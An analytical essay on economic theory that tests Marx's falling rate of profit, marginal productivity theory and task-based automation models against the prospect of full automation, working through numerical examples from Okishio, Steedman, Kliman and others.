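# Testing Marxian, neoclassical and task-based economics against the prospect of full automation

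## What is being compared: theories of value, wages, the return on capital and profit

Under full automation, machines would do all the work that employers now pay people to do. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about what happens when machines replace workers, and three bodies of theory now give rival answers. In the theory of Karl Marx (1818–1883), profit comes from human labor, so the rate of profit tends to fall as firms spend more on machines and less on wages. In neoclassical growth models, the textbook account of how capital and labor produce output, the outcome depends largely on how easily firms can replace people with machines. In the newer task-based models, production consists of many tasks, and automation means that machines take over some of them.

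All three approaches yield forecasts for wages, the income of people who own capital, and profits. Comparing these forecasts takes some care because Marx's theory rests on a different account of what makes goods valuable, and economists in different traditions use the word "profit" for different sums of money.

### Where value and incomes come from

For Marx, the value of a good is the labor time that goes into making it, including the past labor in its materials and in the machines that wear out along the way. *Capital Volume One* (1867) splits a capitalist's outlay in two. Constant capital (c) is spent on machines and materials, and it only passes its own value on to the product. A machine that costs £1,000 and lasts 1,000 days passes on £1 a day and can never add more than it cost. Variable capital (v) is spent on wages, which depend on what workers need to live on. It grows in use because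 workers can add more value than they cost to hire. In Marx's example, a worker adds the equivalent of a day's wage, three shillings, in six hours, but the working day can run to twelve. The value from the extra hours is surplus value (s), which in Marx's theory is the source of all profit.

Marx knew that individual goods do not sell at their labor values. In *Capital Vol. III Part II* he worked through five industries, each with a capital of 100 and surplus value equal to its wage bill. An industry that spends 60 on machines and materials and 40 on wages produces a surplus of 40, while one that spends 95 and 5 produces a surplus of 5. Competition between capitals equalizes the rate of profit, so every industry earns the average, 22. Goods from the highly mechanized industries therefore sell above their value and goods from the labor-intensive ones sell below it, and the deviations in each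 direction total 26. A company with almost no workers and very high profits is thus no evidence against Marx, since on his account its profit is surplus value that workers elsewhere produced. Only the profit rate of the whole economy can count for or against him. Marx also noticed that his calculation ignored the fact that firms buy their inputs at market prices, not labor values, but he judged that he did not need to pursue the problem. Economists of the physical-surplus approach later dropped labor values and derived prices and the profit rate from physical inputs, physical outputs and the wage.

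The marginal theory starts from buyers. In *The theory of political economy* (1871), Jevons argued that value "depends entirely upon utility", against the then common view that it originates in labor. John Bates Clark gave the classic statement for incomes in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), arguing that under free competition wages tend to equal the part of output traceable to labor, and interest the part traceable to capital. Clark saw that these parts cannot be found by inspection, since a man who fishes from a canoe cannot sort his catch into a pile due to his effort and a pile due to his equipment. They can be found by measuring how output changes when a worker or a machine is added. Suppose ten bakers with four ovens bake 1,000 loaves a day, and an eleventh baker with the same ovens would raise that to 1,060. The marginal product of a baker is then 60 loaves, and competing bakeries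 will bid the wage up to roughly the price of 60 loaves but no further. The same reasoning determines what an additional oven can earn. A machine can therefore bring its owner an income well beyond its own wear and tear because output is higher with it than without it, and nothing in the argument requires that income to come from anyone's unpaid work.

Task-based models keep this theory of incomes but describe production differently. In a textbook neoclassical model, the economy combines a quantity of capital with a quantity of labor, while in a task-based model it completes many separate tasks, each with its own cost for people and for machines. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a simple version in which either labor or capital does each task, whichever is more efficient, and the wage is the marginal product of labor in the tasks that people still do. Restrepo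 (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, allows people and machines to work side by side on the same task, but they too earn what they add to output at the margin. Wage data could therefore favor a task-based model over a textbook neoclassical one without helping to settle the dispute about value between Marx, the physical-surplus economists and the marginalists.

### The four quantities

The **real wage** is pay per worker or per hour, adjusted for prices, so it depends on the price index used. A gap opened between American productivity and real hourly pay from the early 1970s to about 2000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* (2017) found that virtually all of it came from using one price index for output and another for pay.

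The **labor share** is the part of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. It counts a chief executive's salary the same way as a cleaner's, so it doesn't measure inequality among workers. The self-employed are harder to account for because their income combines pay for their work with a return on their shops and tools. The Bureau assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this assumption gave them more labor income than total income, implying a negative return on their capital. The labor share can be calculated from gross output, which includes depreciation (the part of production that only replaces worn-out capital), or from net output, which excludes it. In the Bureau's view, gross output is suited to studying whether pay keeps up with productivity, and net output to studying how much of what people could consume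 goes to workers.

The real wage and the labor share can move in opposite directions. If output per worker doubles while the labor share drops from 55 to 40 percent, the average worker's pay still rises by 45 percent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is now the normal case. They estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries further automation would raise wages even as it lowered labor's share, and that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their proof assumes competitive markets, so it does not cover a labor share that falls because firms have gained power over prices.

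The **return on capital** is the yearly income from capital after depreciation, divided by the value of the capital stock. **Pure profit** is what remains after workers are paid and capital has earned the return its owners require. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) gives the example of a firm that owns its offices and laptops. The offices are worth $880,000 and must earn 5 percent a year. The laptops are worth $70,000 and must earn 41 percent, to cover their rapid loss of value as well as the cost of the money tied up in them. Using this capital therefore costs $72,700 a year, an implicit cost because the firm owns the capital and pays no rent on it. If the firm adds $500,000 of value and pays its staff $360,000, its pure profit is $67,300.

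In Clark's theory, no such sum exists in the long run. Under full competition, prices cover wages and interest and leave nothing for the entrepreneur, so pure profit appears only where some change or obstacle has disturbed competition. *Theories of Profit* recounts that the classical economists treated "normal profit" as more or less the same thing as interest. Marx's definition of profit is broader still, because it includes the whole surplus over costs, whether the owner thinks of it as interest or as gain. A forecast that automation will drive profits to zero therefore means to a Marxist that owners of capital will end up with nothing, but to a follower of Clark it means that competition has worked and capital still earns its ordinary return.

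### One set of accounts, read two ways

A hypothetical economy produces 100 in a year, after subtracting the materials used up in production. Workers receive 55, close to the latest American share of 53.0 percent, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for the third quarter of 2026. Depreciation is 15, which leaves 30 as net income for the owners of a capital stock worth 300. The owners require a return of 6 percent because they could get that much from an equally risky investment elsewhere.

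| Entry | Amount | In the marginal theory | In Marx's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 55 | Labor's marginal product, if markets are competitive | Variable capital, v |
| Depreciation | 15 | Cost of replacing worn-out capital | Part of constant capital that passes into the product |
| Net capital income | 30 | 18 normal return + 12 pure profit | Surplus value, s |
| Capital stock | 300 | Base for the return on capital | Constant capital, c |
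| Yearly rate | | 30/300 = 10% | 30/(300 + 55) ≈ 8.5% |

The labor share is 55 percent of gross output, or about 65 percent (55/85) of net output. The capital share in the usual sense is the other 45 percent of gross output, which goes to owners. Barkai's capital share includes only depreciation and the normal return, 15 + 18 = 33 percent here, and excludes the 12 percent that is pure profit.

Marx's rate of profit is lower than the return on capital because it has a larger base. In *Capital Vol. III Part I* he divided surplus value by all the capital the owner has advanced, s/(c+v), including machines that will last for years and have so far passed on only a little of their value. So c is 300 in the denominator, although only 15 of it enters the year's product. The 8.5 percent also assumes that employers advance a full year's wages. If they advance one month's wages at a time and recover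 the money from sales, the wage capital tied up at any moment is about 4.6, and the rate rises to 9.8 percent. The rate of surplus value, s/v, and the organic composition of capital, c/v, also matter for Marx's forecast. In these accounts the first is 30/55, or about 55 percent, and the second is 300/55, or about 5.5. Marx's argument for a falling rate of profit starts from the claim that mechanization raises the organic composition.

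The split of the 30 into 18 and 12 is much less certain than the other numbers, because nobody observes the required return. Barkai estimated it from the cost of borrowing, the return that shareholders expect, depreciation, the expected change in asset prices, and taxes. With a capital stock of 300, each percentage point of error in the required return moves 3 units between normal return and pure profit, so a required return of 10 percent would leave no pure profit. The split depends just as much on the size of the stock, and national accounts can miss capital such as designs or company know-how. If the true stock were 500, a required return of 6 percent would absorb the whole 30, leaving no pure profit (ignoring the corrections that output and depreciation would also need). Marx's rate of profit does not depend on the required return, so it could stay steady while pure profit rose steeply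 in an economy where monopolies grow and interest rates fall.

The theories disagree most about the 30. In Marx's theory, the machines contributed exactly 15 to the year's product, which is their own wear, and workers added the remaining 85 but received 55. In marginal theory, capital contributed that 15 and also most of the 30, because output would have been lower by that much without the machines. The 12 is then a sign that competition is weak or that something is scarce. Both theories fit a single year's figures equally well, so any test has to rest on how the figures change as machines take over more of the work.

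### Two meanings of full automation

"Full automation" may mean that machines *can* do every task, even if people still do some of them, or that machines *do* every task and nobody has a job. Restrepo draws this distinction when he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do all the work that people do. AGI in this sense makes it feasible to do all work with compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. It may still not be worthwhile to use compute for everything, because compute is scarce and has other uses.

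Suppose the compute needed to replace a bookkeeper for a year could produce $60,000 worth of something else. An employer then saves money by keeping a bookkeeper who asks for less than $60,000, even if software could do the job perfectly. The wage settles near the cost of the compute and stays there however rich the economy becomes. If output per worker grows from $100,000 to $1 million while pay stays at $60,000, the labor share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. In Restrepo's model, the labor share keeps falling towards zero while wages stay positive.

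In an economy without labor there is no wage to measure, and the labor share is zero. Labor would not disappear just because machines could do every task. That would also require, for example, compute so cheap that the wage on offer is too low for anyone to accept, or incomes from capital or the state large enough that people stop looking for work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a reason to expect a lasting period in which machines can do all work but people still do some of it. Physical tasks that people find easy, such as moving about and handling objects, can require enormous amounts of computing, so people may keep doing them long after machines are able to.

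Economists who model the approach to full automation still disagree about wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages may rise forever if there are always more complex tasks left for people, but collapse if machines take over every task. Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. His argument for that result no longer holds if land or energy is also scarce, and Korinek and Suh likewise find that such scarcity can make the fall in wages worse.

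In Marx's theory the difference between the two situations is larger. As long as some people work for wages, v is above zero and there can be surplus value, so the rate of profit can fall a long way and still be positive. Once nobody works, v and s are both zero, and so is the rate of profit, however much the machines produce. On the marginal theory, the owners of those machines would still earn whatever an additional machine adds to output. The two theories therefore give opposite answers about an economy without labor. While people still have jobs, both are compatible with a falling labor share and a positive income for owners, so they are much harder to tell apart.

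## Deriving the Marxian prediction while workers remain

Marx expected the rate of profit, s/(c+v), to fall even while firms still employ people. He worked out the argument in manuscripts that his collaborator Friedrich Engels edited and published in 1894 as the third volume of *Capital*. The argument begins with individual firms, each of which mechanizes to earn more.

### From competition to a falling rate

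A firm that brings in a better machine needs less labor per item than its rivals, but it can sell at close to the going price and keep the difference. As the machine spreads, the price falls until it no longer covers the costs and usual profit of firms using the old method, so they have to buy the machine too. The extra profit then disappears, but the industry now has more capital in machines and less in wages. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx called the resulting fall in the rate of profit "wholly independent of the will of the capitalist".

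In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx showed the fall in the rate of profit arithmetically, using 100 workers whose weekly wages total £100 and who produce a surplus value of £100. With £50 of constant capital (machines and materials), total capital is £150 and the rate of profit is 100/150, or 66⅔ percent. He then raised constant capital in steps to £400 and changed nothing else, which lowers the rate to 100/500, or 20 percent. The surplus is the same, but it is divided by more than three times as much capital.

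Total profit can grow while the rate of profit falls. In another of Marx's examples, the number of workers rises from two million to three million and surplus value rises from 2 million to 3 million, while constant capital grows from 4 million to 15 million. Profit increases by half, but the rate of profit falls from 33⅓ to 16⅔ percent. Large and growing profits therefore fit Marx's forecast, provided that capital grows faster than profit.

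The argument rests on the premises that surplus value comes only from living labor, the work people do in the current period, and that the value of machines and materials grows faster than the wage bill. *Capital* supports the second premise by observing that each worker handles ever more equipment and raw material. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) derives it for AGI. Every task that AGI takes over adds to constant capital and removes a wage from variable capital, so c/v rises with adoption. But this holds only for a given level of AI capability. In the same model, the cost of replacing a task falls as capability grows, and if it falls fast enough, c/v can drop for a while even as AGI takes over more tasks.

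### The ceiling on the rate of profit

Employers might keep the rate up by getting more surplus out of each worker. Marx agreed that they would, but he argued that this has a limit. Two workers who each work 12 hours a day can supply at most 24 hours of surplus labor, "even if they could live on air", which is half the 48 hours supplied by 24 workers who each do two hours of it.

The limit can be stated exactly. Living labor adds a value of v + s. Surplus value cannot be larger than that, and the capital advanced cannot be smaller than c, so

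s/(c+v) ≤ (v+s)/c.

The two sides are equal only if wages are zero. The first row of the table is one of Marx's own examples, and the other rows show the same example with more mechanization.

| c | v | s | Rate of profit, s/(c+v) | Ceiling, (v+s)/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| 160 | 20 | 20 | 11.1% | 25% |
| 190 | 5 | 5 | 2.6% | 5.3% |

In the second row, employers could restore the 20 percent rate of profit by cutting the wage bill from 20 to 6.7, which would raise surplus value to 33.3. In the third row, living labor is down to 10, so even if people worked for nothing, the rate would be only 10/190, or 5.3 percent.

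A falling ceiling doesn't force the rate of profit down until the two are close. In the hypothetical economy used earlier, the rate of profit was 8.5 percent and the ceiling was 85/300, or 28 percent. If constant capital grew from 300 to 425, the ceiling would drop to 20 percent. But if the value of wages also fell from 55 to 35, the rate of profit would rise to 10.9 percent. Workers need not be worse off, since 35 may buy more goods than 55 did if goods now take much less labor to make.

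In ordinary economic statistics, which measure v + s in money, the ceiling holds under any theory, because v + s is then net output and profit can never exceed net output. Marx made a stronger claim, since he held that v + s depends on the hours people work. In marginal theory, extra machines can raise net output without extra hours, so net output per unit of capital need not fall when hours per unit of capital do.

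### Cheaper machines and higher exploitation

Marx thought the main puzzle was why the rate of profit had not fallen faster. In *Capital Vol. III Part III* he listed the forces that slow the fall. Employers lengthen the working day, speed up the work, or push wages below what workers need to live on. Unemployed people provide cheap labor for new industries that use few machines, and foreign trade brings in cheaper food and materials. Large joint-stock companies such as railways often pay their investors less than the average profit, so they do not drag that average down. Of the forces Marx listed, cheaper machines and a higher rate of exploitation, s/v, matter most for automation because both result from the same rise in productivity that drives mechanization.

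Doubling the number of machines in the first row of the table raises constant capital from 80 to 160 only if each machine keeps its value. If each machine loses half its value, c stays at 80 and the rate of profit stays at 20 percent. If each loses 60 percent, c falls to 64 and the rate rises to 23.8 percent. Marx knew this, but he thought the value of constant capital would normally keep growing, though more slowly than its physical volume, and he treated exceptions as isolated cases. He didn't prove that they must be rare, and they may not be for computing equipment, which loses value quickly.

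Exploitation rises because higher productivity also makes food, clothing and other necessities cheaper. Workers then need fewer hours to produce their own wages, so more of the day is surplus labor. Marx expected s/v to rise as the rate of profit fell, so his forecast depends on c/v rising faster.

This makes the law hard to test. Marx wrote that it "acts only as a tendency" and that its effects become pronounced only in certain circumstances and after long periods. The law explains any fall in the rate of profit, and stronger counteracting forces explain any rise. Links' *The declining rate of profit* reasons this way about the period from 1991 to 2021. It attributes a rise in profit rates to the opening of the former Soviet bloc and China, which doubled the workforce available to capitalist employers from about 1.46 billion to 2.93 billion, and treats the rise as evidence of the law's relevance.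 The history may be right, but on this reasoning no path of the profit rate could count against Marx. A test needs either an advance forecast of how much cheaper machines will become and how much exploitation will rise, or a case where the ceiling is so low that neither could prevent a fall. Marxists disagree about the law too. Reading Capital's *Chapter 13* notes that the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich rejects it.

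### Okishio's theorem

A passage in *Capital* that Engels reworked from Marx's notes describes a machine that a capitalist would refuse to buy. The machine halves the labor needed to make each item and triples the equipment wear per item. Wages drop from 2 shillings to 1, and wear rises from half a shilling to one and a half. The item now contains less labor in total, so its value falls from 22 shillings to 21, but it still costs 20 shillings to make. The firm gains nothing, because it pays for only part of the labor that the machine saves. Firms choose techniques by cost, and in 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio worked out what this implies for the rate of profit.

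He assumes that the real wage is a fixed basket of goods per hour of work, and that firms adopt a new technique only if it lowers the cost per unit at current prices. He also assumes that competition gives every industry the same rate of profit before and after the change, that each industry makes a single product, and that production uses no scarce natural inputs such as land. Under these conditions, a new technique cannot lower the economy's rate of profit. It raises the rate if the innovation occurs in a "basic" industry, one whose output goes directly or indirectly into the goods workers buy. An innovation in luxury goods leaves the rate unchanged.

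An economy that produces only corn illustrates this. Corn is both the wage and the capital, as seed and feed for draft animals. Producing 100 bushels with the old technique takes 50 bushels of seed and feed and 100 hours of work, paid at 0.3 bushels an hour. The new technique uses more animals, so it takes 60 bushels but only 50 hours.

| Per 100 bushels produced | Old technique | New technique, same real wage | New technique, wage rises with output per hour |
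|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and feed (c) | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Hourly wage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wage bill (v) | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Profit (s) | 20 | 25 | 16 |
| Organic composition (c/v) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Rate of exploitation (s/v) | 67% | 167% | 67% |
| Rate of profit | 25% | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Farmers adopt the new technique because it cuts their costs from 80 bushels to 75. Output per hour, net of seed and feed, rises by 60 percent, from 0.5 to 0.8 bushels. If the wage stays at 0.3, employers keep the whole gain and the rate of profit rises, although c/v has more than doubled. If the wage also rises by 60 percent, s/v is unchanged and the rate of profit falls, as in Marx's series. The disagreement between Marx and Okishio is therefore about wages, since Marx's basic calculation holds the rate of exploitation constant and Okishio's holds the real wage constant.

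The ceiling in the corn economy falls from 100 to 67 percent, but at a fixed wage it can never fall below the profit rate farmers already earn. Once they can make 100 bushels at a cost of 75, they will refuse any technique that uses more than 75 bushels of seed and feed for the same output, even one that needs no workers. A technique that uses exactly 75 has a ceiling of 25/75, or 33.3 percent, which is the current rate of profit.

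The Links article objects that Okishio assumed that machines always cheapen enough to offset their growing number. In the corn example, however, c/v rose sharply and the profit rate still rose. That result comes from the cost rule and the fixed wage, not from that assumption.

Nakatani and Hagiwara (1997), in *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit*, show that the theorem still holds when firms introduce new products, provided that workers never end up worse off, and report that others had proved it for durable equipment. It can fail when one process yields several products at once, or when firms judge a technique at prices that later change. They conclude that if the rate of profit falls in the long run, rising real wages must be the cause. This conclusion is closer to the view of David Ricardo, the English economist on whose work Marx built, than to Marx's. Liu (2025), in *What is the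 Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, points out that Ricardo blamed falling profits on rising wages, while Marx blamed them on mechanization itself.

Okishio did not prove that the rate of profit cannot fall. Samuel Bowles, who published a simple proof of the theorem in 1981, wrote that it "clearly does not disprove" the tendency, because the outcome depends on the wage. Some evidence supports the theorem. Li, Gu and Liang found that in American nonfinancial companies between 1947 and 2018, a rising organic composition went with a higher rate of profit once they controlled for real wages. In *Competition and Production Prices* (2001), forty years after his original paper, Okishio described his theorem as a comparison of two equilibria that has no realistic meaning if competition never brings the economy to the second one.

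### Valuing inputs at the price paid

The temporal interpretation of Marx objects mainly that, in Okishio's calculation, firms buy their inputs and sell their output at the same prices. Kliman (2005), in *The Okishio Theorem*, argues that this is an unstated premise, and that it fails when innovation is continuous, because goods take less and less labor to make and their prices, measured in labor time, keep falling. He therefore values inputs at the price the firm paid. Suppose a firm spends 100 on inputs and wages and ends up with 25 percent more goods than it used. If prices hold steady, it sells them for 125 and earns 25 percent. If prices fall by 8 percent during production, it sells them for 115 and earns 15 percent.

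Kliman's own example approaches these rates. It has two industries, wheat and iron, with a constant real wage, an equal rate of profit in both and a new cost-cutting technique in every period. Output and the use of iron grow by 10 percent a period but hours of work by only 1.2 percent, so prices in labor time eventually fall by 8 percent a period. The rate of profit rises from 22 to 25 percent when calculated Okishio's way, but falls from 22 to 15 percent when calculated with the prices firms paid.

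Freeman (1998), in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, extends the argument to equipment that lasts for years. If a firm buys a computer for £3,000 and the price drops to £1,000, the usual calculation values the computer at £1,000 and leaves out the owner's loss. Freeman counts what the owner paid, so the total capital in the denominator of the rate of profit grows whenever owners invest part of their profits. Surplus value cannot exceed living labor, which limits the numerator. If living labor is 40 a year and a capital of 80 grows by 10 a year, the capital reaches 160 after eight years and the maximum rate of profit falls from 50 to 25 percent. Freeman concludes that, at a constant real wage, the rate of profit must fall until accumulation stops in value terms, as it does in a slump. This happens with or without technical change, so his version of the law depends less on mechanization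 than Marx's did.

Mohun and Veneziani (2009), in *The Temporal Single-System Interpretation*, reply that Okishio's theorem is mathematically true and that the supposed refutations only show what happens when its assumptions are dropped. Their main criticism concerns the amount of money that represents an hour of labor, which the temporal writers often hold constant. Each period's amount depends on the previous period's, and Mohun and Veneziani find no consistent definition of the first. Kliman and Freeman (2006), in *Replicating Marx*, had argued that a unit of money always buys some positive amount of labor, so a starting value must exist. Mohun and Veneziani answer that this argument gives no formula to calculate it.

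The result depends heavily on this ratio. If the money equivalent of an hour of labor rose by 8.7 percent a period in Kliman's example, money prices would stay level and firms would record a profit rate of 25 percent. Kliman would correct for that rise, as one corrects for inflation, and still arrive at 15 percent. But whichever rate one uses, owners in his example end each period with 25 percent more goods than they used up. Kliman is right that Okishio compared two equilibria and that steady innovation may keep an economy from reaching the second. But his falling rate measures profit in labor time, and it can fall while owners' command over goods grows faster and faster. Kliman and Freeman claim only that Marx's reasoning was consistent, not that he was necessarily right about the economy.

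### Letting wages respond

*The Dynamics of the Profit Rate in an Extended Okishio Framework* (Liuh, 2025) keeps Okishio's way of setting prices but drops his fixed wage. One industry adopts a new technique and a second copies it with a delay. New techniques lower costs, which pushes the rate of profit up, but wages rise in response to the gain, which pushes it down. The rate of profit rises when β × k is below 1 and falls when it is above 1, where β is how strongly wages respond and k is how much a 1 percent wage rise adds to unit costs.

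In Liuh's simulations, the rate of profit rises throughout when β is below 2.9, rises and then falls when β is between 2.9 and 3.8, and falls throughout when β is above 3.8. The model does not show which of these paths to expect. Liuh cites OECD data in which real wages grew by 2.1 percent a year and labor productivity by 1.9 percent, and puts β at about 1.1. At that value, the profit rate in the simulations would rise steadily. Yet Liuh also writes that the rate falls by more than 3 percentage points when β stays above 1.

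In the model, "productivity" is output per unit of total cost, including materials, while the OECD figure is output per hour of work. In the corn economy, the rate of profit stays at 25 percent if the wage rises by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4 bushels. That wage increase is five times the 6.7 percent rise in output per unit of cost at the old wage, but only a little over half of the 60 percent rise in output per hour. The derivation is also inconsistent, because Liuh's wage rule ties wages to productivity after the wage increase has affected costs, while the proof uses productivity before that effect. Under the rule as written, wages can grow only while the rate of profit is rising, so the path with a falling rate of profit is impossible. All three paths do follow if wages respond to the savings that new techniques would bring at the old wage.

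How wages respond to automation is the crucial unknown, and Marx's own account of that response works against his forecast. He expected mechanization to create unemployment, and competition for jobs among the unemployed to keep wages low. In the corn economy, if the wage stays at 0.3 bushels, mechanization cuts the labor share of net output from 60 to 37.5 percent and raises the rate of profit to 33.3 percent. The rate of profit falls below its old level only if the wage rises above 0.4 bushels, which would give workers more than half of net output.

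## Checking the Marxian prediction in an economy without labor

In a fully automated economy nobody earns a wage, so how wages respond no longer matters. Living labor, v+s, is zero, so the ceiling on Marx's rate of profit, (v+s)/c, is also zero as long as the machines have any value. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel concluded in *Late Capitalism* (early 1970s) that automation would bring capitalism to an "absolute inner limit". He thought a capitalist economy could never automate all of its industry and agriculture, because without workers there would be no surplus value for owners to live on.

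Morris-Suzuki (1984), in *Robots and Capitalism*, accepted this for an economy that has automated everything, including services, but expected that capitalism could survive highly automated factories for a long time. She argued that robots separate workers' knowledge from the workers themselves. For example, an experienced spray painter guides a robot's arm through a job, and the robot then repeats the movements without the painter. Firms still need people to write and improve the robot's instructions, and those people produce surplus value. But software doesn't wear out, so the labor that went into it is spread over more and more products, and once rivals have the same technique, profits dwindle. Firms can escape this only by constantly introducing new products and methods.

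Mandel had considered this way out and rejected it, because he thought that turning all workers into scientists would undermine the hierarchy that employers depend on. Morris-Suzuki answered that much knowledge work was becoming as routine as factory work. But she expected machines to gradually take over innovation too, so that Mandel's limit "recedes, but does not disappear". Her evidence came from Japan, where the number of robots rose from about 3,000 in 1978 to over 19,000 in 1982 while companies' rate of profit stayed between 5 and 6 percent. This hardly tests Mandel's claim, since Japanese employment grew by about 8 percent between the mid-1970s and 1982.

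### Steedman's three industries

A year later, in the same journal, the economist Ian Steedman replied with *Robots and Capitalism* (1985), which argued that full automation exposes a limit of the labor theory of value but does not end capitalism. He used the physical-surplus approach, which solves for prices and a profit rate that is equal across industries. Labor enters the calculation only as a cost.

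His economy makes software, hardware and one consumption good, and production uses up all the software and hardware within one period.

| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labor used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | L | 5 software |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 hardware |
| Consumption good | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 consumption good |

Together the industries use 5 units of software and 8 of hardware, exactly what they make. The net product is therefore one unit of the consumption good, which workers and owners divide between them. Let pₛ and pₕ be the prices of software and hardware in terms of the consumption good, w the wage and r the rate of profit. If employers pay wages at the end of the period, sales in each industry cover costs and the going profit when

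(pₛ + pₕ)(1 + r) + wL = 5pₛ
(3pₛ + 5pₕ)(1 + r) = 8pₕ
(pₛ + 2pₕ)(1 + r) = 1

Steedman first sets L at 1 and the wage at 0.5. The rate of profit is then 13.31 percent, with software at 0.226 and hardware at 0.328. Owners earn 0.5 on their stock of both, which is worth about 3.75. Surplus value is also 0.5, because one unit of labor produces one unit of net product and workers receive half.

Now suppose that software also makes itself, so L = 0. Writing R for 1 + r, the first equation gives pₕ/pₛ = (5 − R)/R and the second gives pₕ/pₛ = 3R/(8 − 5R). Setting the two equal and multiplying out leaves

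2R² − 33R + 40 = 0.

The roots are 1.3173 and about 15.2. The larger root would require a negative price, so the smaller one gives the rate of profit, 31.73 percent. Surplus value has dropped from 0.5 to 0, while profit has doubled from 0.5 to 1, which is the whole net product.

The old technique would earn the same 31.73 percent if its workers were unpaid, because the term wL drops out of the first equation whether w or L is zero. Prices and profits are therefore identical in the two cases, although in Marx's theory an unpaid worker yields a surplus value of 1 and an absent worker yields none.

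The increase is this large partly because Steedman removes the worker without adding any equipment. If the automated process needed two units of hardware instead of one, the rate of profit would be 17.1 percent. If it needed three, the rate would be 7.3 percent, but firms that could hire labor at 0.5 would not adopt the process because it would raise their costs. Okishio's theorem relies on the same rule, that firms adopt a new technique only if it lowers their costs. A positive rate of profit needs only a physical surplus, meaning that the economy produces more than it uses up.

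Steedman compared one unit of labor with none, but the stages in between matter for Marx's theory. In the table, the wage stays at 0.5 while the labor needed to make software falls.

| Labor, L | Rate of profit at market prices | Surplus value, in labor time | Software and hardware, in labor time | Marx's rate, in labor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 0.5 | 4.33 | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 21.7% | 0.375 | 2.17 | 17.3% |
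| 0.1 | 29.6% | 0.095 | 0.43 | 21.9% |
| 0 | 31.7% | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

Even Marx's rate of profit rises as workers are replaced. Software and hardware take less and less labor to make, so constant capital loses value as fast as living labor shrinks, and the ceiling on the rate stays at 23 percent throughout. Once no workers remain, surplus value and constant capital are both zero, so the rate is undefined. It would be zero only if the machines were assigned a positive value, such as the money their owners paid for them.

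### Dmitriev's challenge and the Marxian replies

Vladimir Dmitriev (1868–1913), a Russian mathematical economist, argued around 1900, long before Steedman's example, that a fully automated economy could earn a profit. Later economists regarded him as the first "Neo-Ricardian", according to the HET Website's *Vladimir Karpovich Dmitriev*. *Sraffa on von Bortkiewicz* (2006) reports that the Italian economist Piero Sraffa, after whom the physical-surplus approach is often named, probably learned of Dmitriev through the economist Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz.

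*Sraffa/von neumann and falling rate of profit* (Bhandari, 2002), a post to an economists' mailing list, describes a simple version of Dmitriev's economy devised by the economist Spencer Pack. Computers are the only input. In a year, 28 computers make 56 new ones, 16 make 48 units of gold and 12 make 8 units of wheat. All 56 old computers wear out. Since 28 computers turn into 56, the rate of profit is 100 percent. If a unit of gold costs $1, a computer costs $1.50 and a unit of wheat $4.50. Owners start the year with computers worth $84 and end it with goods worth $168.

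Cockshott (2002), a computer scientist who defends the labor theory of value, replied on the same list that the example does not contradict the theory, because the theory does not apply where no human labor is used. He also asked what prices could leave this economy without a profit. If a computer costs the same at the end of the year as at the start, the computer industry can break even only if computers are free. Cockshott thus keeps the labor theory for economies where people work but gives up Mandel's limit, because he offers no reason why owners would stop earning profits once no one works.

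Fred Moseley, an American Marxist economist, defends the limit in his 2016 replies to Kliman (2016) in *All Value-Form, No Value-Substance*, a series of critical comments on Moseley's book about Marx. He argues that Marx's theory determines total profit before prices. Surplus value equals the hours of surplus labor multiplied by the money value of an hour. Dividing it by the money that owners have advanced gives the rate of profit, and prices follow from that rate. With no surplus labor, the rate is zero, however many goods the machines produce. Moseley grants that such an economy is technically possible, but says it could not exist under capitalism because nobody would produce for no profit.

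Kliman also believes that surplus labor is the only source of profit, but he denied that Moseley could reach this result, because Moseley assumes that in equilibrium each good has the same price as an input and as an output. In Kliman's example, one industry uses 8 units of good B to make 10 units of good A, and the other uses 4 units of A to make 10 of B. With no wages to pay, 6 units of A and 2 of B are left over. Kliman pointed out that if input and output prices are equal, profit equals the price of these leftover goods, which must be positive unless both goods are free. The rate of profit is 77 percent, compared with 11 percent when workers receive 6 units of B.

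Moseley answered that he does not derive the rate of profit from price equations, so the 77 percent was not his result. He had earlier tried to show that his method gives a different rate in the version with workers, 29 percent instead of 11. But Kliman noted that one of Moseley's two industries would then earn 85 percent and the other would lose 14 percent, so Moseley had not equalized the rates. Moseley came to accept that given physical quantities allow only one equalized rate, while insisting that his own theory starts from money and hours of labor. He eventually conceded to Kliman that under full automation goods would have to sell for less than the same goods had cost as inputs, and that prices would fall again in the next period, and he concluded that such an economy "has no long-run."

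The concession brings Moseley close to Kliman's position. Kliman uses the temporal interpretation, which values inputs at the price the firm paid. In Pack's economy, owners paid $84 for their computers and no labor added value, so under this interpretation the whole output would also be worth $84. Every price would halve, to $0.75 for a computer, $0.50 for a unit of gold and $2.25 for a unit of wheat, and none of the three industries would make a profit.

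But these owners are doing well. Every year they can replace all 56 computers for $42 and keep 48 units of gold and 8 of wheat. If they would rather expand, they can use every computer to make more computers and double their stock in a year. I find it hard to see why they would shut down, as Moseley expects, since an owner who did so would save nothing and lose the gold and the wheat.

Kliman (2001), in *Simultaneous valuation vs. the exploitation theory of profit*, had already worked out that to answer Dmitriev, a defender of Marx must deny either that the price of the surplus goods counts as profit or that the goods could have a price when nobody works.

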